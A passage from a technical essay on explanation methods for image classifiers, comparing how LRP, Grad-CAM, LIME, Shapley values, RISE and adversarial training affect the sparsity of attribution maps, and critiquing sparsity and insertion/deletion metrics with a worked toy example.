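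Sum-to-output completeness doesn't prevent such omissions. Suppose A is a black object that looks the same in the baseline as in the picture, so the baseline already scores 0.6. Along the path, A doesn't change and B never exceeds it, so both get zero. C gets 0.3 and D gets 0.1, which add up to the required 1.0 − 0.6. The map still omits the strongest evidence and is identical to the one from masking one region at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's output is close to zero, which would catch this case.

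### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit passes its share, called relevance, to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the notation of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, the basic rule is

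Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, zⱼ is the total that unit j received, and R is relevance.

This rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 received +5 from one input and −4.9 from another, for a total of 0.1. The basic rule gives the inputs 5/0.1 = 50 and −4.9/0.1 = −49. These sum to 1, but a unit of little importance has produced two enormous scores. Researchers have developed several variants to prevent this. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, while the γ-rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before working out the shares:

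| Rule | Input contributing +5 | Input contributing −4.9 | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 4.55 | −4.45 | 0.09 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.96 | −0.96 | 1 |

With the ε-rule, this unit passes on only 9% of its relevance, and the rest disappears. A unit that received +5 and +4.9 would pass on 91%. Weak and contradictory signals therefore fade on the way back, while strong ones survive. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) recommends the rule for this reason, to get sparser and less noisy results. However, the map loses sum-to-output completeness. The network's biases (constant terms) also absorb some relevance.

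The γ-rule keeps the total relevance but shifts it towards positive evidence. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), the main drawback of these variants is that someone has to adjust the settings or combine rules for each dataset. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets ε to 0.001, while Bach and colleagues set it to 100 for an older type of image classifier, partly because of how the maps looked. The two models have different scales, so these values aren't directly comparable, but in both cases the choice of ε affects how much relevance disappears.

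On the toy classifier, the basic rule gives the same result as Integrated Gradients if the maximum passes everything to A. With ε = 0.25, the attributions shrink to 0.48, 0, 0.24, 0.08, 0, 0. Their proportions stay the same because the formula has only one sum. Adding ε makes a map sparser only when the network has several units and some lose more than others.

Bach and colleagues made LRP maps coarser by changing how relevance was distributed. From a chosen layer down to the input, they spread each unit's relevance evenly over its inputs instead of according to each input's contribution. The same network and photograph gave fine lines or broad patches, depending on the layer where this began. They suggested that a pathologist might use the broad map to locate suspicious tissue and the fine one to check what the classifier responded to.

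### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces broad patches because it stops before it reaches the pixels. It works with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, H₁ to H_K, the same units that DD-CAM selects from. As *Saliency Maps* sets out, the method calculates one weight for each feature map and adds the weighted maps together:

wₖ = average of ∂S/∂Hₖ over all positions in the grid

map = ReLU(w₁H₁ + … + w_K H_K).

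Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so regions that count against the label disappear from the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports a 14 by 14 grid for the networks VGG and AlexNet. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell corresponds to 256 pixels, or 0.5% of the area, and enlarging the map to full size blurs neighbouring cells together. Grad-CAM would therefore show blobs even if such a network depended on ten scattered pixels.

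Vision transformers don't have convolutional feature maps, but *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* applies Grad-CAM to them by arranging the last block's tokens in a grid and enlarging it. *Saliency Maps* describes a variant called Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a fine map from another method. A pixel is bright in the product only if it is bright in both maps, so the product is usually sparser than the Grad-CAM map.

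Averaging the gradients causes a more serious problem. Suppose a feature map detects wheels and finds one at the top of the picture and one at the bottom, each with strength 1. The later layers use only the top position, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 at the bottom. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that number, so both wheels get 0.5, although the bottom one cannot affect the output.

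Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested this at full scale in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (IJCAI 2025). They permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lower part of a VGG network's last feature maps to the later layers, so nothing in the bottom 54 rows of pixels (24% of the image) could influence the label. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs reasonably well, with its top label correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

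They then built two sets of test images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen part. One set combined ImageNet photographs, and the other came from an image generator. They measured how much of a map lay in the unseen part by dividing the L2 norm of that part by the L2 norm of the whole map. The correct score is 0, but Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the combined photographs and 21.6% on the generated images. These percentages aren't shares of the total attribution, and a completely even map would score about 49%. Grad-CAM therefore favoured the visible part, but it also highlighted objects that the network could not use.

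Six related methods did the same, with averages from 18.5% to 55.8%. HiResCAM was the exception, at exactly 0. It multiplies each position of a feature map by the gradient at that position, without averaging, so the bottom wheel in the example gets 1 × 0 = 0.

The researchers also proved that, for a simple network with random weights and enough filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image contains some activity, even in the unseen half. The proof covers only untrained networks, which is why the experiment matters. Both the proof and the experiment concern networks that treat positions in the last feature maps differently. Many newer networks, including the standard ResNet, average each feature map over all positions before the final layer. The gradient is then the same at every position, so averaging it changes nothing. Grad-CAM's blobs are still coarse in those networks,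 but this error cannot occur.

### Methods that mask many regions at random

LIME, Shapley values and RISE all mask combinations of regions, so they can detect evidence that occurs twice. They differ in how they turn the results into a map.

#### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which divides the image into superpixels and greys out random combinations of them. It then looks for a simple formula g that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible. The formula adds up one weight for each visible superpixel, and the best weights minimise

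Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with at most K weights different from zero.

The sum runs over the masked images z, and π(z) gives more importance to those that resemble the original. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 in their image example and displayed only superpixels with positive weights. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle. The maximum size of a LIME explanation therefore depends on someone's judgment of how much the reader can handle. If the image has 50 superpixels of equal size and K is 10, the explanation covers at most 20% of the image, even if the classifier needs more.

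In the toy classifier, the weights for A and B shrink as π concentrates on images closer to the original, where more regions are visible. Suppose each region is visible, independently of the others, in a share q of the weighted samples. The maximum of A and B is 1 whenever A is visible, and also in a share q of the samples where A is masked, because B is visible in those. The weight for A is therefore 0.6 × (1 − q), and B gets the same. If q is 0.5, both get 0.3. If q is 0.8, both get 0.12, while C keeps its 0.3. As q approaches 1, the weights for A and B approach zero, and LIME gives the same answer as masking one region at a time. With q = 0.8 and K = 1, the explanation would be C alone, which isn't sufficient for the label.

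Superpixels can't explain some predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classifies sepia-toned images as retro. The tone covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of a particular superpixel can't explain the label.

#### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players. For images, imagine restoring the regions of a fully masked image one at a time, in random order, and crediting each region with the change it causes. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

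φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i visible) − f(S visible)].

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain region i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and n is the total number of regions. The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in S come before i.

In the toy example, A adds 0.6 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after. Each case occurs in half the orders, so A gets 0.3, and so does B. C always adds 0.3 and D always adds 0.1. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, which sum to 1.0. Shapley values always have sum-to-output completeness, because the credits within each order add up to the full change in output from the masked image to the original.

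Because shared evidence is divided among the regions that carry it, each region looks fainter as their number grows, and the map can become very diffuse. If 100 regions carried the same evidence instead of two, each would get 0.6/100 = 0.006. D, with 0.1, would look much more important than any of them, although any one of the 100 could keep the label alone and D could not. A Shapley map can therefore be diffuse even when there is a tiny sufficient set.

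Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! possible orders, and that even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Practical tools therefore use samples, superpixels or approximations. Sarpong and Commey note that LIME's regression can also produce Shapley values if it weights the masked images in a particular way. This link explains why LIME's 0.3 for A and B at q = 0.5 matched their Shapley values, though the two methods don't agree in general.

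#### RISE

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, skips the regression. It covers the image with many random masks and gives each pixel the average output over the images in which that pixel was visible:

RISEᵢ = average of f(masked image), given that pixel i is visible.

In the toy example, with each region visible half the time, the average score over all masks is 0.65. Averaging only over the masks that show A gives A a score of 0.8. B and C also get 0.8, D gets 0.7, and E and F get 0.65. The classifier never uses E or F, but they get about four fifths of the highest score because the other regions were often visible at the same time. Subtracting 0.65 from every value turns this diffuse map into a much sparser one with the same ranking. The values become 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05, 0 and 0, which are half of the regions' Shapley values.

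With real images, using a limited number of masks adds random variation to these averages. RISE also enlarges its masks smoothly from a coarse grid, so neighbouring pixels are usually visible together and get similar scores.

### The toy maps side by side

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | F | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one region at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Plain gradient, ties to A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
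| SmoothGrad | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| LIME, 80% visible, no cap | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| RISE, 50% visible | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 4.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline, ties to A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The gradients sum to 1.0 only because the toy formula is so simple. Plain gradients have no such property in general.

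The sparsest map leads to the largest set when regions are restored in order of rank, as ReX does with pixels. That map comes from masking one region at a time, and it ranks C and D first, which together are not enough for the label. The other four regions are tied at zero, so the search must restore one to three more to reach A or B, for a final set of three to five regions. With the Integrated Gradients ranking, the search restores A and stops. With Shapley values, it restores one region, or two if C comes first in the three-way tie.

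### How training changes the map

The same method can also give sparser maps on a network that was trained differently. The best-studied example is adversarial training, which makes classifiers resistant to tiny, deliberately harmful changes in the image. Each training step first alters the image to increase the network's error as much as possible within a fixed limit per pixel, then trains the network on the altered image.

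Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out why this should produce sparser maps in the simplest case, a network with one layer and two classes. The network multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. The correct label y is +1 or −1, and the training error is a function g of −y × (w · x), which grows as the evidence for the correct label weakens. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most r, the most harmful choice is to move every pixel by r in the direction that weakens the evidence. The error becomes

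g(r × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) − y × (w · x)).

The attacker can now exploit every weight in proportion to its size, so a weight is worth keeping only if the pixel's connection with the label outweighs this harm. Chalasani and colleagues define the strength a of a feature as the average of y × xᵢ, after centring the values. For a single feature with a non-zero weight of the right sign, the average change in the weight's size during a training step is at most a positive number times (a − r). With r = 0.1, the weight of a feature of strength 0.02 shrinks towards zero, while that of a feature of strength 0.5 can keep growing. Ordinary training has no such threshold, so many weak features keep noticeable weights.

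In this kind of network, the Integrated Gradients attribution of each pixel is proportional to (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ, so if most weights are close to zero, most attributions are too.

The theorem covers one training step rather than the final weights, and it assumes that the features in question are independent of the others once the label is known. Neighbouring pixels are not. The experiments also suggest that something else happens in deep networks. Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with L1 regularisation, a standard technique that penalises the total size of the weights:

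| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (table of features, one layer) | 0.06 | 2.5 points | 0.06 | 2.6 points |
| Spambase (table of features, one layer) | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| MNIST (deep network) | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (deep network) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (deep network) | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |

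All the sparsity gains are for Integrated Gradients. In one-layer models, penalising the weights worked about as well as adversarial training, as the theory predicts, but it had little effect in deep networks. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that sparse attributions in deep networks don't necessarily come from sparse weights, so their theory explains the one-layer results much better than the deep ones.

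#### Sparser but less stable

Bhusal and colleagues trained three versions of a network on each of three datasets: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and an added smoothing block. The block blurs the network's internal feature maps slightly, recombines them and adds the result to the originals. The idea is to suppress sudden local jumps in the internal signals, which would otherwise make the gradients jump too. Each cell gives the three versions in that order:

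| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini, plain gradients | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 |
| Gini, Integrated Gradients | 0.77, 0.83, 0.82 | 0.61, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.63, 0.66, 0.67 |
| Output-side instability, plain gradients | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | 89.9, 79.9, 80.3 | 90.9, 80.5, 80.8 | 96.3, 70.8, 66.6 |

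Adversarial training made plain gradients much sparser on the two datasets of small images, but barely changed them on ImageNette, whose images are 224 by 224 pixels. This may be because the attacks used in training were weaker on ImageNette. On a scale from 0 to 1, they could change each pixel by up to 0.1 in the small images, but only by 1/255, or about 0.004, in ImageNette.

That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chalasani and colleagues report an attack size of 1.0 for CIFAR-10, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255, which would make it as weak as the ImageNette attack. Training against it still raised the Gini index of Integrated Gradients by 0.081 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.03 on ImageNette. If that reading of the scale is right, a weak attack is enough to get most of the gain on CIFAR-10 with little loss of accuracy. Training against an attack about 25 times as strong raised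 the index by 0.10 but lowered accuracy by 10.4 points instead of 0.57.

The ImageNette networks are a poor basis for conclusions about large images. They lost the most accuracy even though they were trained with the weakest attack, and the adversarially trained one classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly. Each step of the attack was also twice as large as the total change allowed, which is unusual.

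For stability, Bhusal and colleagues distinguish two measures. On the input side, they added noise that didn't change the label and compared the maps before and after. Adversarial training made the maps more similar, and smoothing helped further. The output-side measure looks at nearby images with the same label and takes the largest value of

relative change in the map / change in the logits.

A high value means that the map changes a lot while the outputs hardly change. By this measure, adversarial training made both kinds of map less stable on all three datasets.

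The formula may account for part of this. Adversarial training is meant to keep the outputs steady, which shrinks the denominator. If it halved the change in the map and cut the change in the logits to a third, the ratio would rise by 50% even though the map had become steadier. The relative change also divides each pixel's change by its original score, so pixels with scores near zero can dominate the result, and sparser maps have more such pixels. It would help to see the numerator and denominator separately.

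Smoothing kept nearly all the sparsity and lowered the instability, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the instability of plain gradients fell only from 2.55 to 2.54, which is negligible given that the paper reports both 4.36 and 4.16 for Integrated Gradients on what appears to be the same smoothed network. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter lowered the instability of plain gradients to 10.01 but raised that of Integrated Gradients to 11.94, above the 9.19 without any smoothing. Participants in an accompanying user study rated the smoothed networks' maps highest, but smoothing lowered accuracy on ImageNette by another 4.2 points.

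Adversarial training produces a different classifier, whose cleaner maps don't explain the original's decisions. The maps also don't show whether the new classifier needs fewer pixels, because Bhusal and colleagues measured how concentrated the maps were, not the size of sufficient sets. For example, if training stopped the toy classifier from using D, the Integrated Gradients map would change from 0.6, 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 to 0.6, 0, 0.3, 0, 0, 0. The map would be sparser, but the smallest sufficient set would still be one region.

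## Measuring size and sparsity

Sparsity can be computed from the scores in a map alone, but measuring explanation size requires testing a set of pixels on the classifier. Other measures combine the two by ranking the pixels with the map and then recording how the classifier responds.

### Measuring a set

For an image of n pixels and a sufficient set S that keeps at least a share δ of the original confidence,

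size(S) = |S| / n.

The size ranges from 0, when the fully masked image already passes the test, to 1. It does not reflect where the pixels are, whether they form one patch or many specks, or whether other sets would also pass. For a soft mask, the usual equivalent is the average mask value. A mask of 0.1 everywhere then has the same size, 10%, as a mask that keeps a tenth of the pixels intact, although the uniform mask shows a faint version of the whole image.

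Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, combine size and confidence in one score. They draw the tightest rectangle around the whole salient region, cut it out, stretch it to the network's input size and run the classifier on it. The score is

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p),

where a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the probability of the class on the crop. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, the best possible score is about −3.0, and there is no upper limit. Cropping needs no replacement value, but it changes the object's scale and proportions. To apply the score to an attribution map, one also needs a cut-off for what counts as salient, which is chosen on separate images, as Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) explain in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*.

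For areas above 5%, the score is log(a/p). A crop of 20% with a probability of 0.8 and a crop of 10% with a probability of 0.4 both score −1.39, even though the classifier may no longer predict the label for the second. Areas below 5% are counted as 5%. If p is 0.6, crops of 4% and 0.5% both score −2.48, but without this floor they would score −2.71 and −4.79. The score also doesn't measure how few pixels a scattered set contains, because two pixels in opposite corners produce a rectangle that covers the whole picture.

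### Measuring a map

The measures in this group start from the size of each score, ignoring its sign. Let pₖ be pixel k's share of the total, with the pixels sorted from the lowest share to the highest. The Gini index, in the form that *H-Sets* (2026) uses, is

G = 1 − 2 × Σ pₖ × (n − k + 0.5) / n.

It is 0 for an even map, and its maximum is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.83 for six regions and almost exactly 1 for a photograph. For the toy map from masking one region at a time, the only non-zero shares are 0.25 for D and 0.75 for C, so

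G = 1 − 2 × (0.25 × 1.5/6 + 0.75 × 0.5/6) = 0.75.

Entropy measures how evenly the map spreads its total:

H = −Σ pₖ × log(pₖ).

The entropy H of a normalized attribution map ranges from 0, when a single pixel has all the attribution, to log(n), when all n pixels have equal scores. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of pixels or regions. For example, a map with k equal nonzero scores and zeros elsewhere has exp(H) = k.

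Many papers divide H by log(n) instead, which makes large differences look small. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports normalised entropies of 0.875 for its own method, ERIG, and 0.998 for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-101. For maps of 224 by 224 pixels, these correspond to effective sizes of 26% and 97% of the image.

Area above a threshold is the share of pixels whose score has an absolute value of at least τ. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), a study of text classifiers, sets τ to 0.1 and warns that a result of zero is not a good sign, since it only means that every score was low relative to the threshold. A fixed threshold works poorly for pixels. If the scores are all positive and add up to 1, for example, at most ten pixels can reach 0.1. It is better to divide all the scores by the highest one before applying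 the threshold.

Mass around zero does this. Warnecke and colleagues proposed it for classifiers in computer security, and Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, included sparsity among four criteria modelled on theirs when they compared 20 explanation methods for networks that detect malware domains. After scaling the map so that its largest absolute score is 1,

MAZ(r) = share of pixels with an absolute score of at most r.

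A sparse map has a high MAZ even at small r. A pixel with scaled score s counts towards MAZ once r reaches s, so it contributes 1 − s to the area under the MAZ curve from r = 0 to r = 1. Averaged over all pixels, this area equals 1 minus the mean scaled score. A single extreme pixel can therefore make a map look sparse by pushing all the other scaled scores towards zero.

None of these measures depends on where a map's pixels are. Myana and colleagues point out that shuffling the pixels into random noise doesn't change the map's Gini index or entropy.

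### Adding the classifier's response

Effective complexity is the number of top-ranked pixels that the classifier needs to stay within a chosen tolerance of its original output. With one replacement value, this is the smallest k for which

|f(x) − f(only the top k pixels)| ≤ ε.

It ranges from 0 to n and uses the ranking but not the scores themselves. It is a set size and, like the size of a ReX set, can be large just because the ranking is poor.

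Insertion and deletion curves do not require a choice of tolerance. Insertion restores the pixels of a fully masked image from the highest score to the lowest, and deletion masks the pixels of the original image in the same order. Each curve plots the class probability at every step, and the measure is the area under the curve, from 0 to 1. A good map has a high insertion area and a low deletion area. Gupta and colleagues prefer the insertion area to a test at one size because it compares methods at equal sizes and covers many sizes.

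The insertion area does not distinguish well between small sets, however. Suppose that the probability jumps from 0 to 1 after 2% of the pixels are inserted with one ranking and after 4% with another. The areas are 0.98 and 0.96, a difference that is easy to overlook although one set is twice as large as the other. The size at which the curve crosses a stated confidence is more informative here.

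### The toy maps measured

The table applies the measures to three toy maps. The curves use the toy score instead of a probability and are averaged over the six steps. Tied regions are ordered alphabetically.

| Measure | Masking one region at a time | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Effective number of regions | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Regions scoring at least 0.1 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
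| Mass around zero, r = 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Effective complexity, ε = 0.1 | 3 to 5, depending on ties | 2 | 2 or 3, depending on ties |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The map from masking one region at a time is the sparsest in all of the first four rows, but it is sparse because it leaves out A and B, the strongest evidence. A sparsity figure therefore needs a measure of faithfulness beside it.

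One such measure may not be enough. Deletion also rates this map above Integrated Gradients, because masking A first does nothing while B is still visible. Using only the Gini index and the deletion area, one would therefore prefer the map that missed A and B. Insertion reveals the mistake, since C and D together can't restore the label. But insertion also rates Integrated Gradients above Shapley values, although only the Shapley map shows B. Insertion gives better scores to rankings that quickly assemble a sufficient set, while deletion does so for those that quickly assemble a necessary one. Breaking ties at random and averaging the results doesn't change how either measure orders the three maps.

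*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) illustrates the same problem with sparsity using two maps of a satellite image that is almost entirely forest. An occlusion map that highlights nearly all the trees has a Gini index of 0.08, while a layer-wise relevance propagation map that concentrates on a small area has 0.47. The paper calls the second map compact but misleading. I only partly agree. The diffuse map is easy to read, but a network could well recognise a forest from one small patch, and the Gini index doesn't show whether this one did.

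### Agreement between the measures

The largest recent comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), covers models that process the text, layout and image of scanned documents together. It applied 13 attribution methods to four models and eight datasets, then correlated the rankings that different measures produced. The Gini index, entropy and the share of non-negligible features correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66. Effective complexity correlated only very weakly with the Gini index and entropy, and not at all with the share of non-negligible features.

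Saifullah and colleagues first grouped all the scores into the same words and image patches, so differences in resolution can't explain the disagreement. One would expect effective complexity to differ from the other three measures, because it is the only one that runs the model. But the other three agree only moderately with each other, which makes a ranking of methods by "sparsity" harder to interpret if it doesn't name the measure. Most of the differences between methods on the Gini index also weren't statistically significant.

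The satellite study found worse agreement on one of its datasets. It rescaled entropy so that higher means simpler, as with the Gini index:

| Method | Gini index | Rescaled entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Occlusion | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.7. Five methods are too few to support a firm conclusion, and on a second dataset DeepLIFT beat Grad-CAM on both measures. The study also tested whether each measure stays steady under harmless changes and reacts to disruptive ones. On a scale where 1 is ideal, entropy scored 0.63 and the Gini index 0.57. The best measure in the study, which assesses the stability of maps, scored 0.79.

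Myana and colleagues compared six methods on six ImageNet networks. By entropy, ERIG gave the most concentrated maps on all six networks. By the Gini index, IDGI ranked first on five of them and ERIG ranked in the middle. But they calculated entropy from a greyscale picture of each map and the Gini index from a different rendering. For Integrated Gradients on the ResNet-101, the normalised entropy is 0.998 and the Gini index is 0.70, and no single array of that size could have both values. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from the renderings. One likely cause is that a greyscale picture of a map with negative scores shows zero as mid-grey, so an empty background is counted as a large area of equal, nonzero scores.

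IDGI also overlapped least with the labelled objects on all six networks, and Myana and colleagues conclude that it concentrates on noise. But their overlap test penalises maps with a few very high values. It scales each map from 0 to 1 and keeps the pixels above a series of thresholds, which leaves almost no pixels in these maps. The measured overlap is then very low, even if all the remaining pixels lie on the object.

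Sometimes an apparent disagreement is a matter of reading the scale the wrong way round. Kares and colleagues measured maps for a ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Sparseness | Entropy | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.43 | 10.49 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 10.11 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 9.30 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

They treat low sparseness as concise, so sparseness rates Grad-CAM as most concise, while entropy favors Guided Backpropagation. But their software, Quantus, calculates sparseness as a Gini index, on which higher values mean sparser maps. With sparseness interpreted this way, the two measures rank the methods in the same order. If the maps had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the entropies correspond to effective sizes of 72%, 49% and 22% of the image.

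Insertion and deletion still produce different winners in this table. They also used different replacement values, a blurred copy for insertion and black for deletion. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports the same kind of conflict among insertion, deletion, ROAR and the related test ROAD, and notes that a deliberately wrong map, Fake-CAM, can outscore leading methods on existing measures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes conflicting results between studies to inconsistent replacement values, datasets and masking thresholds.

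### How processing changes the number

Even with one measure, routine processing can change the result more than the choice of attribution method does.

#### Resolution and enlargement

Merging the toy regions into the pairs {A, B}, {C, D} and {E, F} and adding the scores within each pair gives the same map for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values: 0.6, 0.4, 0. Its Gini index is 0.40, down from 0.67 for Integrated Gradients and 0.43 for Shapley values. Real networks show a similar effect. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) measured maps at several resolutions for CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and for versions made resistant to adversarial attacks. The Gini index stayed fairly stable for the standard network but changed more for the resistant ones, so a comparison between them depends on the resolution.

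Enlarging a coarse map causes a different error. If one cell of a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid holds the whole score, enlarging the grid to 224 by 224 by repeating each cell's value gives an effective number of 256 pixels. The Gini index doesn't change, because every cell grows by the same factor. Smooth (bilinear) enlargement raises the effective number to about 700. A Gaussian blur applied for display has a similar effect. It makes sense to calculate sparsity at the map's original resolution and to pool finer maps to that resolution before comparing them.

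#### Signs and normalisation

In the altered toy classifier, where F counts against the label, Integrated Gradients gives the six regions scores of 0.6, 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2. With absolute values, the Gini index is 0.56 and the effective number of regions is 3.3. With only the positive scores, the Gini index is 0.67 and the effective number is 2.5. The positive-only map is sparser because it leaves out the evidence against the label. Adding scores before taking absolute values can also hide evidence. In Saifullah and colleagues' documents, Integrated Gradients sometimes gave a word's text a positive score and its position a negative one, and the two nearly cancelled when added.

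Subtracting a constant from every score changes both the Gini index and the entropy, but dividing every score by a constant changes neither. For the toy RISE map, subtracting 0.65 raises the Gini index from 0.05 to 0.43 and lowers the effective number of regions from 6.0 to 3.7. Software that rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 does this subtraction automatically. Capping the highest scores for display generally makes a map less sparse.

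#### Black backgrounds

Pixels with a score of zero still count towards n. Adding six black border regions with zero scores to the toy image raises the Gini index of the Shapley map from 0.43 to 0.72. The map now looks sparser than the Integrated Gradients map without a border, though its effective number of regions is still 3.7. It is therefore unsafe to compare Gini indices between clothing pictures on black backgrounds and ordinary photographs, even with a method that doesn't multiply by the pixel values. The effective number avoids this problem unless it is divided by n to get a percentage.

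#### Averages

If a classifier needs 2% of the pixels in each of nine images and 82% in a tenth, the mean is 10%, which matches none of the images. The median is 2%, but on its own it doesn't show that the tenth image requires far more. Averaging entropies can also mislead, because for two maps with effective numbers of 100 and 10,000, the exponential of the average entropy is 1,000, while the average of the effective numbers is 5,050. The results should also include images for which the search found no set, because leaving them out makes the classifier appear to need fewer pixels.

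### What to report

From eleven surveys, *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) identifies five recurring problems in this field: measures with no stated purpose, results without their context, few checks of how sensitive a measure is, disagreements that nobody discusses, and patchy availability of code. It proposes a standard card for reporting. For explanation size, such a card would have to state:

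- whether the set is sufficient, necessary or complete, and how much confidence it must keep;
- the replacement value, and the classifier's output on the fully masked image;
- the unit of selection (pixels, patches or superpixels) and the image's resolution;
- the search method, and whether it guarantees any kind of minimality;
- the median and spread of the sizes, the number of images, how someone chose them, and how many searches failed;
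- for a sparsity figure, the exact formula, the map's resolution, the treatment of negative scores and any normalisation or smoothing, together with insertion and deletion results for the same maps.

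## Testing whether a small explanation is an artefact

Suppose that a search keeps 4% of a photograph's pixels, and the classifier still gives the original label when grey covers the rest. The set is sufficient, but the test doesn't show that these pixels are why the classifier gave the whole photograph that label, because the masked photograph is a new image. Gupta and colleagues object that the positions of the grey pixels may carry information, so the output can depend on the shape of the mask as well as on the pixels it leaves visible.

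Searching for a mask makes it more likely that the mask's own shape produces the label. A random mask would rarely have such a shape, but a search tries thousands of masks, or adjusts one with gradients, and keeps whatever produces the label.

Adding a second label, "fence", to the toy classifier shows the problem. Suppose "fence" scores 0.15 for each border between a visible region and a masked neighbour in the row from A to F. The whole image has no such borders, so "fence" scores 0. With only C and E visible, there are four borders, so "fence" scores 0.6 and the original label scores 0.3. This makes {C, E} a sufficient set for "fence", even though the "fence" score doesn't depend on what any region contains.

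### Masks that support a wrong label

Gupta and colleagues produced such masks for a real network on CIFAR-10. The network labelled one picture "ship" and another "bird", each with a probability of at least 0.99. It gave a probability of at most 0.00001 to "cat" on the ship picture and to "frog" on the bird picture. The researchers then searched for masks that would raise the probabilities of these two wrong labels. The insertion area was 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog", compared with 0.94 and 0.90 for masks supporting the correct labels. Someone who saw only the frog mask and its score would have little reason to doubt the mask.

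The insertion test never blends pixels, so the "frog" result doesn't come from repainting the bird.

Gupta and colleagues turn completeness and soundness in the proof sense into scores. With f as the probability of a label on the whole image and g as the insertion area of the map that the method produces for that label, they define

completeness = min{max(g, ε₁) / f, 1}

soundness = min{max(f, ε₂) / g, 1}.

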